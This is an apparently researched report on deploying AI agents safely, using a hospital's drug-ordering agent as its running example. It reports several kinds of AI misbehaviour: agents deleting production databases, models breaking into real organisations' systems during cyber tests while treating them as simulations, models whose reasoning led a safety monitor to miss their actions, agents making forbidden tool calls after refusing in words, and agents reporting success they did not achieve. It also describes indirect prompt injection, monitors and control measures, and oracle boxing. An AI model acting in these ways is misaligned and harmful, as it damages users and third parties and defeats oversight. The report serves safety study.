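When an action had gone through but the confirmation was missing, frontier models told to act exactly once checked before retrying, and produced duplicates in only 0.5% of runs, compared with 18% for weaker models. But when the first request was still on its way, checking found nothing, and the frontier models produced duplicates in 56% of runs. When the network delivered a request twice, 74% of their runs had duplicates. In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task, which fits the earlier evidence that agents overrate their own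 success.

Li proved that checking alone cannot solve the problem. To ensure that a patient eventually gets the drug even if the first order is lost, an agent must send a second order at some point, say after ten minutes. If the first order is just slow and arrives after twenty minutes, the agent cannot tell at ten minutes that it wasn't lost, so it sends the second order and the patient has two. Waiting longer helps only if the hospital knows the longest possible delay. In Li's simulations with very variable delays, waiting even an hour in each run worked less well than changing the services.

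The change is to let the agent attach a unique label, called an *idempotency key*, to each order. The agent reuses the label when it retries, and the pharmacy carries out only one order per label. When Li made every service accept such keys, agents used them in 98% of runs, and the share of runs with duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. A hospital would therefore gain more from a pharmacy system that accepts keys than from a more careful model. Software that silently resends failed requests for the agent cut the share of runs in which every action happened exactly once from 72% to 50%.

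### Fifty steps

Small error rates add up over a long task. If each step succeeds with probability r, and the steps are independent, the probability that all n steps succeed is rⁿ. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes fifty steps without an error about 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰).

| Reliability of each step | No errors in 10 steps | No errors in 50 steps | No errors in 200 steps |
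|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 8% | Under 0.01% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 82% |

The formula overestimates the failure rate if the agent can repair its mistakes. If the agent notices and fixes half of them, the rate of uncorrected errors falls to 0.5% per step, and 78% of fifty-step tasks end without one. Many mistakes also do little harm, such as an unnecessary search of the chart that wastes a second. An unnecessary order is more serious because it may reach the patient.

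Steps are rarely independent, because the model bases each one on the text of the earlier ones. Suppose all the errors come from one run in a hundred, in which the agent opens the wrong chart at the start. Each step is right 99% of the time on average, and 99% of runs are free of errors, but in the remaining run the agent does everything to the wrong patient. A hospital that knew only the average reliability of a step couldn't tell whether the errors were concentrated in a few runs or scattered across many.

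### What a hospital can take back

Researchers worried about side effects long before language models could use tools. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes two ideas from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error. Krakovna and colleagues (2019) penalised agents for making situations unreachable, to discourage them from closing off options unnecessarily. Grinsztajn and colleagues (2021) had agents learn which actions are irreversible from the order of events. For example, an agent that often sees a full vial become empty, but never the reverse, could learn to be careful about emptying vials.

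*Can You Undo It?* (2026) proposes classifying AI agents' actions by how reversible they are. A hospital can delete a draft note but can't take back a drug that a nurse has given. Li's scoring reflects the same distinction. It still counted a customer as a duplicate if the agent charged them twice and then refunded them, because the second charge had happened.

Whether an agent can reverse an action often depends on how it performs the action. At the time an AI agent deleted PocketOS's database, customers who deleted data through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo the deletion. The agent instead sent its request directly to Railway's programming interface, which deleted data immediately. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. Railway recovered the data, and Abdelwahab reports that the 48-hour delay now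 applies to both routes.

The best-documented case of accidental data loss shows how several of these problems can combine. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, Grigorev (2026) describes using the coding agent Claude Code to move a website to Amazon's cloud service on 26 February 2026. He managed his servers with Terraform, a program that keeps a file listing everything it has created. To save perhaps $5–10 a month, he put the site in the same setup as an existing platform for online courses, although the agent had advised him to keep them separate.

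Grigorev had recently changed computers, and the file was still on the old one, so Terraform found no record of any servers and began to create new ones. He noticed, stopped the process and told the agent to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied the old file to the new computer so that the agent could compare the two sets of servers.

The agent replaced the current file with the old one, which listed the live course platform, and Grigorev didn't notice. It then said it would remove everything with a single Terraform command, which would be "cleaner and simpler" than deleting items individually. This seemed sensible to Grigorev, who thought the command would remove only the duplicates. The command destroyed the live platform, including a database with two and a half years of students' work, and deleted the automatic backups.

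Amazon found a copy that Grigorev couldn't see and restored the database 24 hours later. Fortune (2026) traced the loss to a setup mistake that made the automation misidentify what was real and what was safe to delete.

Grigorev was watching and could have stopped the command, so a person's presence was not enough. The agent's message described the method accurately but didn't mention what the old file contained, which was the fact that mattered. He blames himself for relying too much on the agent and on backups he had never fully tested. He now runs every destructive command himself, keeps backups that Terraform does not control, and tests each day that he can restore them.

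### Text that redirects an agent

A language model receives the hospital's rules, the doctor's request and the results of its tool calls as one sequence of text. Markers show where each part came from, and training teaches the model to give some parts more weight. But this weighting is learned and can fail, so a sentence in a document can sometimes influence the model as if it were an instruction from the doctor.

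An agent can mistake text it reads for an instruction even when nobody meant to mislead it. A letter in the patient's chart might include the sentence "continue antibiotics for ten days", which another hospital wrote about an infection she had last year. The agent could treat it as a current instruction. A person can also plant text in a web page or document to redirect any agent that reads it, which security researchers call *indirect prompt injection*. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) note in *Before Retrieval Begins* that web pages can weaken a model's safeguards even when nobody wrote them for that purpose.

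An agent with tools may act on text in outside documents before anyone can step in. A hospital can limit the damage by restricting what the agent can do after it reads such documents, regardless of their contents.

### When a model refuses in words but acts anyway

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, and mostly test this by reading what the models write. Four studies from 2026 tested whether the same models also refuse to carry out harmful requests with tools.

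*Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six models with imitation tools in fields such as medicine, finance and law, asking them to do things that rules in those fields forbid. It scored the models' tool calls separately from their final written answers. It also varied the standing instructions, which said nothing further about safety, added a safety reminder, or encouraged the model to use its tools. The table shows how often each model avoided every forbidden call.

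| Model | No addition | Safety reminder | Encouragement to use tools | Refused in words but made a forbidden call (no addition) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 95% | 74% | 2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 73% | 16% | 21% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% | 57% | 24% | 4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 38% | 50% | 4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 64% | 25% | 8% |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 60% | 15% | 7% |

The safety reminder helped every model, but in 219 cases a model still refused in writing and made a forbidden call anyway. The mismatch was greatest for GPT-5.2 when the instructions encouraged tool use, with forbidden calls in 211 of the 266 cases (79%) in which it refused in writing. The figure for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 7%.

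Claude leads the table mostly because it avoided using tools. When nothing was added to the instructions, it made no tool calls in 74% of cases, and Cartagena and Teixeira counted all of these as safe. When the six models did use tools, they avoided forbidden calls only 11–24% of the time.

The written answer came after the tool calls, so a model could have looked up private data and then refused to reveal it. Cartagena and Teixeira still count this as a violation, because a real system would already have released the data to the agent. That seems right, although the violation is less serious than passing the data on to the user. Refusing after the call helps much less if the call made a payment or deleted something.

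In some runs, separate software blocked the forbidden calls. The models still attempted these calls about as often as before, but private data appeared in their answers less often. The drop was 6 to 31 percentage points when nothing was added to the instructions.

To measure the gap, Gupta and colleagues wrote 2,304 prompts in matched groups of three, one for a chat without tools and two for an agent with tools. They counted how many harmful requests each model refused in chat but answered with an unsafe call in the ordinary setting with tools.

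| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Share of those that led to an unsafe call |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 75% | 52% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 29% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 23% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% |

These are small or older open models, so the range of 10–52% is weak evidence about the best models of late 2026. A call counted as unsafe if it broke at least one of 20 fixed rules. It could do so by asking for protected data, lacking a required approval, sending information to an unapproved recipient or containing words that suggested evasion. Command R 7B had a low figure, but it called a tool for only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe.

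The prompts in each group had the same purpose but different wording. The agent prompts named particular tools, while the chat prompts mentioned none, so some of the gap could come from the wording.

*Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by testing eight open models on the same requests while changing the setting in stages. Telling a model that it was an agent made little difference to how often it refused. Showing it the relevant tools lowered refusals in all eight, even when the instructions asked for an answer in words. Telling it to act lowered them further. Llama 3.1 8B refused 94% of harmful requests in chat, 40% once it could see the tools and 10% when told to act. For Gemma 4 12B, the figures were 94%, 85% and 78%.

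Refusal rates fell by 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points when the models went from ordinary chat to acting through tools. Another model judged the chat answers, while the researchers counted tool calls directly. This difference in measurement can't explain the drop between seeing the tools and being told to act, because the researchers scored both stages the same way. When tools were present, the models' internal activity still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, but the models seem to have needed a stronger signal of harm before they refused.

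Training a model to refuse harmful requests in text may partly carry over to its actions. In a small pilot, Nawal and colleagues trained models this way without tools and tested them with a tool that could only fetch web pages. In the three cases where the trained model still used the tool normally for harmless requests, it fetched pages for fewer harmful ones. Some unsafe calls remained, and the researchers ran each training recipe only once, so the result might not repeat.

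Their main experiment also shows why a low rate of tool calls does not mean a model is safe. Mistral 7B fetched a page for only 8% of harmful requests but gave a harmful answer to 67% of them, mostly from what it had learned in training. A hospital that tested only the agent's orders, or only its answers, could miss dangerous output in the other.

None of the four studies tested the leading models of late 2026. The most recent closed model in any of them was GPT-5.2, and the closed models that Nawal and colleagues tested were older or smaller (GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5). The nearest evidence on newer models comes from an investigation by Claude's developer, Anthropic, into why some of its models had attacked real organisations.

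### Real systems that models took for a simulation

Anthropic tests how well a model can break into computers before releasing it. The model gets a fictional company, a target machine and a piece of secret information to find. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed in July that models had entered the systems of three real organisations during such tests. In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth incident and examined the first three in depth.

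In all four, the instructions said that the model had no internet access, but the test environment was misconfigured and the internet was open. The instructions also did not say which systems were part of the exercise.

In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful package in a public software library. Fifteen outside machines installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. Throughout the incident, the model described the internet as a simulation in its written reasoning.

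Anthropic at first largely believed such statements but later concluded that the model's reasoning was biased. When researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of its tool calls one at a time, the copies judged that 79% of the results came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised signs of the real internet in only 1% of its actions.

The researchers then replayed the moment when Mythos 5 committed to its plan, with stronger hints that the internet was real. Mythos 5 said the target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it still acted outside the test environment in about 45% of replays, as before. When a message stated outright that the system was live on the public internet, it never continued by the same route, but in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated one.

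Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It found a company with almost the same name as the fictional one and recognised that the company was real, but assumed that it was part of the exercise. It downloaded user records and deleted an account. In replays, the model acted against the company's site about two-thirds of the time, with or without further evidence that the company was real. This fell to 23% when a notice on the site forbade access, and to zero when a message from the operator forbade access.

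An agent therefore has to judge whether its actions have real effects and whether it has permission to take them. Mythos 5 failed mainly to recognize that its actions had real effects, and Opus 4.7 mainly misjudged what it had permission to do. A hospital agent could mistake a live chart for a training exercise, or know that the chart is real but wrongly assume it has permission to change it.

In the third incident, an internal research model stopped when it recognised a real company's name. This was partly luck, since it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays from that point. In the fourth, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but the command to do so didn't work. The model tried seven more times, and meanwhile entered an outside organisation's system.

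Models were also more likely to continue once they had started. Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but in only 40% when three of its own turns came in between. The fifty-step calculation doesn't account for this tendency, which can cause one wrong decision to lead to many more.

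Incidents this serious appear to be rare. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe. It considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to attack anything, and has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The search did not cover tests by other organisations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, where Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions during a test in which the institute had deliberately given it internet access.

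Later models did better when Anthropic recreated the situation in a simulation. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In a separate test with ordinary programming tasks, Mythos 5 tried to leave its permitted environment in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none.

The rates of harmful action are hard to interpret. An automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour, which probably raised the rates. The two later models also took severely harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. They might be more careful in a real system, or they might mistake it for a simulation, as Mythos 5 did.

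A model's written reasoning can also mislead the software that monitors it. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions during the incident, because the model's reasoning led it to treat everything as unreal. When researchers removed the reasoning and left the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about half of them.

A hospital would probably test an agent on invented patients before letting it treat real ones. The more realistic the test, the harder it would be for the agent to tell invented patients from real ones. The test system should therefore have no connection to the real pharmacy, so that a wrong guess by the agent can't affect a real patient. Anthropic believes that its own incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended.

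## Asking a person before the model acts

A hospital can require a doctor's approval before its agent orders a drug. The doctor sees an *approval prompt* with two buttons, "allow" and "deny". This turns the order back into a recommendation, so she can still catch a wrong dose or a wrong patient.

The hospital's *safety case*, its argument that the system is safe enough to use, now depends partly on whether the doctor reads the agent's orders before approving them. She may stop most of the bad ones if she reads every order. But if she clicks "allow" without reading, the agent is in effect acting alone, even though her approval is recorded for everything it did.

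### When asking pays

Let p be the probability that a proposed action is wrong and L the loss if a wrong action goes ahead. Let q be the share of wrong actions that the reviewer catches, and c the cost of asking, which is mostly her time and the delay to the patient. Without a prompt, the expected loss is p × L. With one, only the errors she misses do harm, so the expected loss is p × (1 − q) × L + c. Asking is better when

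p × q × L > c

Suppose 2% of the agent's orders are wrong, a wrong order costs 100 units and a prompt costs 0.5.

| Share of errors the doctor catches | Loss prevented | Expected loss with a prompt | Expected loss without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 2 |
| 20% | 0.4 | 2.1 | 2 |

The prompt is worth using only if the doctor catches more than a quarter of the errors. A hospital whose doctors catch 20% would do slightly better without the prompt, but that doesn't make it safe for the agent to act unreviewed. With 20 wrong orders in every 1,000, the hospital would still lose an average of 2 units per order. It needs to reduce the damage a wrong order can do. If it can't, and automatic ordering is worth less than 2 units per order, doctors should keep placing the orders themselves.

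Small mistakes don't justify a prompt. If the agent drafts a note that anyone can correct, L might be 5, and even a reviewer who caught every error would save only 0.1 units per prompt.

Reviewers also refuse some correct actions. Suppose an order is wrong with probability p, the doctor refuses a share f of correct orders, and each such refusal costs m. The hospital should then add (1 − p) × f × m to the cost of asking about each order.

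### How many errors reviewers catch

The least certain number in the formula is q. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, measured it with 80 volunteers, who each decided whether to allow 12 actions by an office agent. Half the actions broke the user's instructions. In one scenario, the user told the agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent asks to send the auditor "report.csv", which looks fine, but it filled that file with raw invoice rows at an earlier step.

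Each volunteer used one of four kinds of prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe actions approved | Good actions refused | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55% | 8% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43% | 10% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 33% | 13% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24% | 14% | 33 seconds |

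The value of q was 0.45 with an ordinary prompt and 0.76 with the best one. Most of the improvement came from giving people the evidence. The further gain from organising it could be due to chance.

The better prompt took twice as long to read. If 16 seconds of a doctor's time counts as a loss of 0.5 units, 33 seconds counts as about 1. For the drug order with a loss of 100, the ordinary prompt would save 0.4 units after subtracting the doctor's time, and the better one would save 0.5. A few extra wrong refusals could erase that difference. If the loss were 1,000, the savings would be 8.5 and 14.1. A hospital could reasonably use short prompts for moderate risks and detailed ones for grave risks.

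These values of q are probably too high for ordinary use. People who see an unsafe request half the time have more reason to stay alert than a doctor who sees one in every fifty requests. On the other hand, the volunteers came from social media, and a pharmacist checking drug orders might well do better.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group was asked to approve each action. In another, a model approved the harmless-looking actions and left the rest to the participant. A third group first set standing rules ("allow", "ask" or "never") for spending, sending, deleting and reading private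 information.

| Who decided | Prompts per person | Excess actions blocked | Time per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| The participant, every time | 18 | 60% | 142 seconds |
| A model, then the participant | 10 | 54% | 120 seconds |
| The participant's standing rules | 11 | 40% | 129 seconds |

The model referred all seven excess actions to the participants, so a person approved every one that went ahead in that group. Standing rules did worst because people chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the excess actions when the software asked. Yan recruited some of this group separately, so the comparison with the other two groups was not fully randomised.

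Not all of these approvals were mistakes. Of the people asked to approve each action, 88% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm the flight, which many travellers would welcome even if they hadn't asked for it. When that call is excluded, the group blocked 68% of the excess actions.

Fewer prompts did not make people more careful in this experiment. Participants approved 40% of the excess actions when they saw 18 prompts and 46% when they saw 10. But the session lasted about 11 minutes, which is hardly long enough for people to tire of prompts.

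### Approval in everyday use

By default, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks its user before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of these prompts and describes *approval fatigue*, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. In a May 2026 post, Anthropic adds that the more prompts users see, the less attention they pay to each.

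The 93% approval rate doesn't establish this on its own, because if only 2% of an agent's actions were wrong, a perfect reviewer would approve 98% of them. To measure how many errors people catch, somebody would have to check which approved actions were wrong.

Developers' own accounts suggest that attention is uneven. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permission requests. About 48% said they read the requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that an agent "defeats the point of being faster" if it needs a click every ten seconds. But 77% said they looked more closely at serious requests, in which an agent asked to write, delete or gain extra privileges.

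Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers and found that careful review of an agent's code didn't carry over to approving its actions. Of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference that could be due to chance. The equivalent in a hospital would be a doctor who reads an agent's notes carefully but approves its drug orders without checking them closely.

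Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to make developers more careful either. Those who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents were more likely to approve actions without close review (70%, against 43% of the rest), even after Wu and colleagues controlled for how much they used agents. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy also tended to look less closely when the agents did ask for approval. Both surveys relied on self-reports, and neither sample represents developers in general.

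Some approval prompts contain too little information for even a careful user to judge the action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) classified 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weak user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command without explaining what it would do to the files. For example, approving "python3 setup.py" allows whatever code that file contains. Since all 290 reports describe failures, they can't show how often review succeeds.

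### What Anthropic's usage data show

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses records of what people did, so it doesn't rely on what they report in a survey. New users of Claude Code, with fewer than 50 sessions, let it act without approval in about 20% of sessions. Among users with 750 sessions, this rose to over 40%. Some of the increase may come from people changing a default setting they never liked.

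Anthropic also examined 998,481 tool calls by agents that its customers had built on its models. It used Claude to assess each call in context, including how risky it was, whether a person was involved and whether the action could be undone. Claude classified 73% of the calls as involving a person in some way and 0.8% as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

Anthropic treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds. Hand checks of samples showed that Claude was nearly always right when it reported no human involvement, but sometimes reported involvement where there was none. A person can also be involved without having approved the specific action. The irreversible calls made up only 0.8% of the sample, but that is still about 8,000 actions. Nearly half of all the calls were for software engineering, where people can usually restore an earlier version, so the irreversible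 share could be much higher in a hospital. Anthropic also could not always tell real actions from tests, or see whether a person reviewed the result later.

Claude detected human involvement in 87% of calls for the simplest tasks and 67% for complex ones, perhaps because people don't want to approve hundreds of steps.

Anthropic sells these agents, so it has a commercial interest in people delegating more to them. It argues in the same report that rules requiring a person to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The experiments by Hossain and colleagues and by Yan partly support this, because people in both approved many actions they should have stopped. Anthropic would prefer that people monitor agents and step in when needed. But its data can't show that this catches more errors, because the company counted interruptions but not the harmful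 actions that users failed to interrupt.

### Software that approves on a person's behalf

In Claude Code's auto mode, another model reviews actions in the user's place. Actions that only read information go ahead without review. So do changes to files inside the project, because the user can inspect and reverse them with version control. Everything else, including most commands and web requests, goes to the reviewing model. It first makes a quick yes-or-no judgement that leans towards blocking, then reasons at more length about whatever it flagged. If it blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software asks the user.

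This check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic's employees. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. If those error rates held for the hospital's drug orders, the check would cut the expected loss from 2 to about 0.34 per order and take negligible time.

The test had only 52 cases, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards. This leaves out actions that nobody noticed, which may be the hardest to catch. Anthropic says that auto mode is no substitute for careful human review where the stakes are high. In most of the misses it examined, the reviewing model had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented.

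OpenAI has a similar system for its coding agent, Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate agent that approves or denies any action that would go outside Codex's restricted workspace.

An outside test produced much worse results for both companies. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave three agents 128 tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files, and looked at how the automatic checks treated actions outside the permitted scope.

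| Agent | Out-of-scope actions approved | Permitted actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

Much of the problem was that requests left out rules the agent needed to know. For example, a user might ask an agent to delete old files for a range of tickets without mentioning that some of the files belong to a colleague. In 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, the agent broke a rule that was neither in the request nor in anything it had read. Stronger reviewing models didn't reliably do better, which makes sense if the problem was missing information.

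Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request stating whose files, which part of the system and which component the agent could touch. On the same 132 actions, the checks missed 8–26%, down from 67–92%, and blocked fewer permitted actions. When the agents repeated all the tasks with these sentences, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. The researchers took the sentences from the benchmark's answer key, and a real user may not foresee which limit will matter. Even so, a hospital that wants its agent to order antibiotics only on one ward should write that down rather than rely on a reviewer to infer it.

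### Every step, a plan, or only some moments

A doctor who approves every step sees each action before it takes effect, but an order with 50 steps would take 50 clicks. She could instead approve a plan to check the allergies, choose from three antibiotics and order the first dose. This takes one decision and lets her judge whether the steps make sense together, which is hard to do from separate prompts. But a plan can't include what the agent hasn't found out yet. If the allergy list rules out all three drugs, her approval no longer covers what the agent does next, so the software should compare each action with the plan and ask again when they differ. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 59% of developers who had interrupted agents for changing more than requested wanted a check-in when an agent left its plan, compared with 34% of the others.

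Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, worked out how to space checks within a long task. Frequent checks waste the user's time, but if checks are rare, an early mistake can spoil every later step, and the user then has to find it and have the agent redo the work. Their method uses the reliability of each step and the time needed for checking, searching and redoing to choose the checkpoints that minimise the expected total time. In a test with 48 people and simulated agents, its checkpoints cut completion time by about 14% compared with a single check at the end, and 39 of the 48 people preferred them.

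The method counts every mistake as lost time and assumes that a person who checks will recognise an error. In the researchers' preliminary study, people missed an error in 5 of 40 trials. A dose can't be redone the way a discharge letter can, so the check on a drug order has to come before the nurse gives the drug, even if the method's calculation puts the check later.

Another option is to let the agent work while a person watches and interrupts. In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69% of practitioners said they interrupted or redirected agents. According to Anthropic, new users of Claude Code interrupted it in 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%. People who approve fewer actions may therefore watch more, though experienced users may also be attempting harder tasks. Only some interruptions are safety checks. Users supplied missing information or corrections in 32% of them, and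 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Watching works only if the person understands what is about to happen and has time to stop it. Grigorev was watching when his agent destroyed the course platform, and the deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds.

The agent could also ask only when it is unsure, which is very efficient in principle. Suppose 20 of 1,000 drug orders are wrong, and the agent flags 100 orders that include 16 of the wrong ones. Since 16% of the flagged orders are wrong, a prompt is worthwhile even if the doctor catches only 20% of errors, because it prevents an average loss of 3.2 at a cost of 0.5. About 0.4% of the other 900 orders are wrong, so even a doctor who caught 80% of errors would prevent an average loss of only 0.36 per prompt, which is less than the cost.

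Agents are not yet good enough at recognising their own mistakes for a hospital to depend on this. The coding agents described earlier could barely rank their successful fixes above their failures. An agent that flagged 100 orders at random would find about 2 of the 20 wrong ones. Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, but Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Code may not be stopping at the right moments.

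A hospital can avoid the problem by basing some prompts on the damage an action could do, which it can assess in advance, rather than on the agent's confidence. Wu and colleagues' survey found majority support for both kinds of prompt: 65% of developers wanted agents to check in before changing critical or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted them to pause when instructions were ambiguous.

### Making mistakes cheaper

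Lowering L reduces the expected loss even when nobody is watching closely. One way to do this is to limit what the agent can reach. A *sandbox* is a closed-off part of a computer where a program can work freely but can't touch anything outside. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that sandboxing cut the number of prompts by 84% in the company's internal use, since an agent doesn't need permission for something that can do no harm. The hospital could similarly give its agent an account that can order only a first dose, from a short list of antibiotics, on one ward. If that reduced the loss from a wrong order to 20, the expected loss would fall from 2 to 0.4, and a prompt would no longer be worthwhile even with a doctor who caught 80% of errors.

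Staging adds a delay between the decision and its effect. The agent's orders could wait in a queue for fifteen minutes before the pharmacy prepares them, giving a doctor or pharmacist time to cancel a bad one. The delay also postpones treatment, and it might be too long for a patient with a fast-moving infection.

An undo button is only useful if somebody notices the mistake in time. Let d be the chance that they do, and U the cost of undoing it. The average loss from a wrong action is then

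d × U + (1 − d) × L

If cancelling a wrong drug order causes a loss of 5 units and staff notice 95% of wrong orders before the nurse gives the drug, the average loss per wrong order is 9.75 units instead of 100, and the hospital doesn't need a prompt. If staff notice only half, the average loss is 52.5 units, and a prompt is worthwhile again if the doctor answering it catches 80% of errors. Being able to undo an action therefore shifts some of the need for checking from before the action to after it, but only 52% of the practitioners in Salerno and colleagues' survey said they checked an agent's work once it had finished.

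Salerno and colleagues recommend that approval prompts make clear whether the user can reverse an action. A doctor could then glance at a draft note and check a drug order more carefully.

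## Would limiting AI to predictions or advice make it safe?

A hospital would not need approval prompts if it took away the agent's tools. The model would go back to displaying a 12% risk or recommending antibiotics, and people would place every order. For more than a decade, researchers have discussed a similar limit for AI far more capable than any hospital model, under which the AI would only answer questions and people would take any actions.

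Limiting an AI to predictions or advice clearly removes some dangers. A model that can only put text on a patient's chart can't send an order twice, delete a database, or cancel a blood thinner to get an antibiotic past the pharmacy's software. It is much harder to defend the claim that this limit would be enough to make very capable AI safe, because people act on a model's output and can write software that acts on it automatically.

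### Tools and oracles

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made an early case for limiting AI in this way in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. His example of a "tool", reproduced in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was Google Maps, which plans routes far better than he could but has no goal that it tries to achieve in the world.

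*Tools versus agents* quotes his definitions. A tool calculates which action would best achieve some aim, then shows the user that action, its likely effects and some alternatives. An agent makes the same calculation and carries out the action. Suppose someone asks for a way to prevent human suffering, and the AI finds two plans, killing everyone and curing every disease. An agent might kill everyone, while a tool would only display that plan.

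Any user would reject that plan at once. A fatal flaw in a 300-page vaccine design would be much harder to find. In the mammogram experiment, even very experienced radiologists got most ratings wrong when the AI's suggestion was wrong. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute answered Karnofsky in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* and called such a system a planning oracle. According to *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction*, he argued that such a tool would be difficult to build, and that it was not obvious that developers should or would choose it.

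The word "oracle", for an AI that can only answer questions, came from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, looked at ways to control a superintelligent one. Karnofsky expected a tool to have no aims of its own, but they considered an oracle that might have flawed ones. *Oracle AI* lists some of the precautions they discussed:

- *Boxing* means physically isolating the oracle from other machines and the outside world.
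- Its keepers need protection from social engineering, in which the oracle talks them into helping it.
- People might ask it only certain kinds of question.
- *Utility indifference* means designing its goals so that it gains nothing by causing or preventing a particular event, such as being switched off.

Boxing can't block an oracle's answers, since people build the oracle to get them. The counterfactual oracle described earlier, which earns rewards only for answers that nobody reads, was a later attempt to address this problem. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous.

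### Scientist AI

The most developed current version of the idea is the "Scientist AI" that Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. It would explain the world without trying to change it. Its world model would generate theories to explain data, and its inference machine would use those theories to estimate the probability that a claim is true. People could use the system for research, or as a *guardrail* that checks an agent's proposed actions and blocks dangerous ones.

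LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio founded in 2025 to build Scientist AI, divides agency into three parts: affordances (the ways a system can affect the world), goal-directedness and intelligence. Taking away a model's tools limits only its affordances. LawZero also wants to limit the model's goals, while making it as intelligent as possible.

The mechanism described in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* begins with *contextualisation*, which separates facts from claims in the training data. If a letter in a patient's chart mentions pneumonia, the data would record that a certain doctor wrote this on a certain date. Whether the patient had pneumonia would remain a separate, uncertain statement.

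The predictor then estimates the probability of such statements by Bayes' rule, which combines a starting probability with the evidence. Suppose 30% of similar patients have pneumonia, and doctors write "pneumonia" for 90% of those who have it and 10% of those who don't. Given the letter, the probability that she had it is

(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 79%

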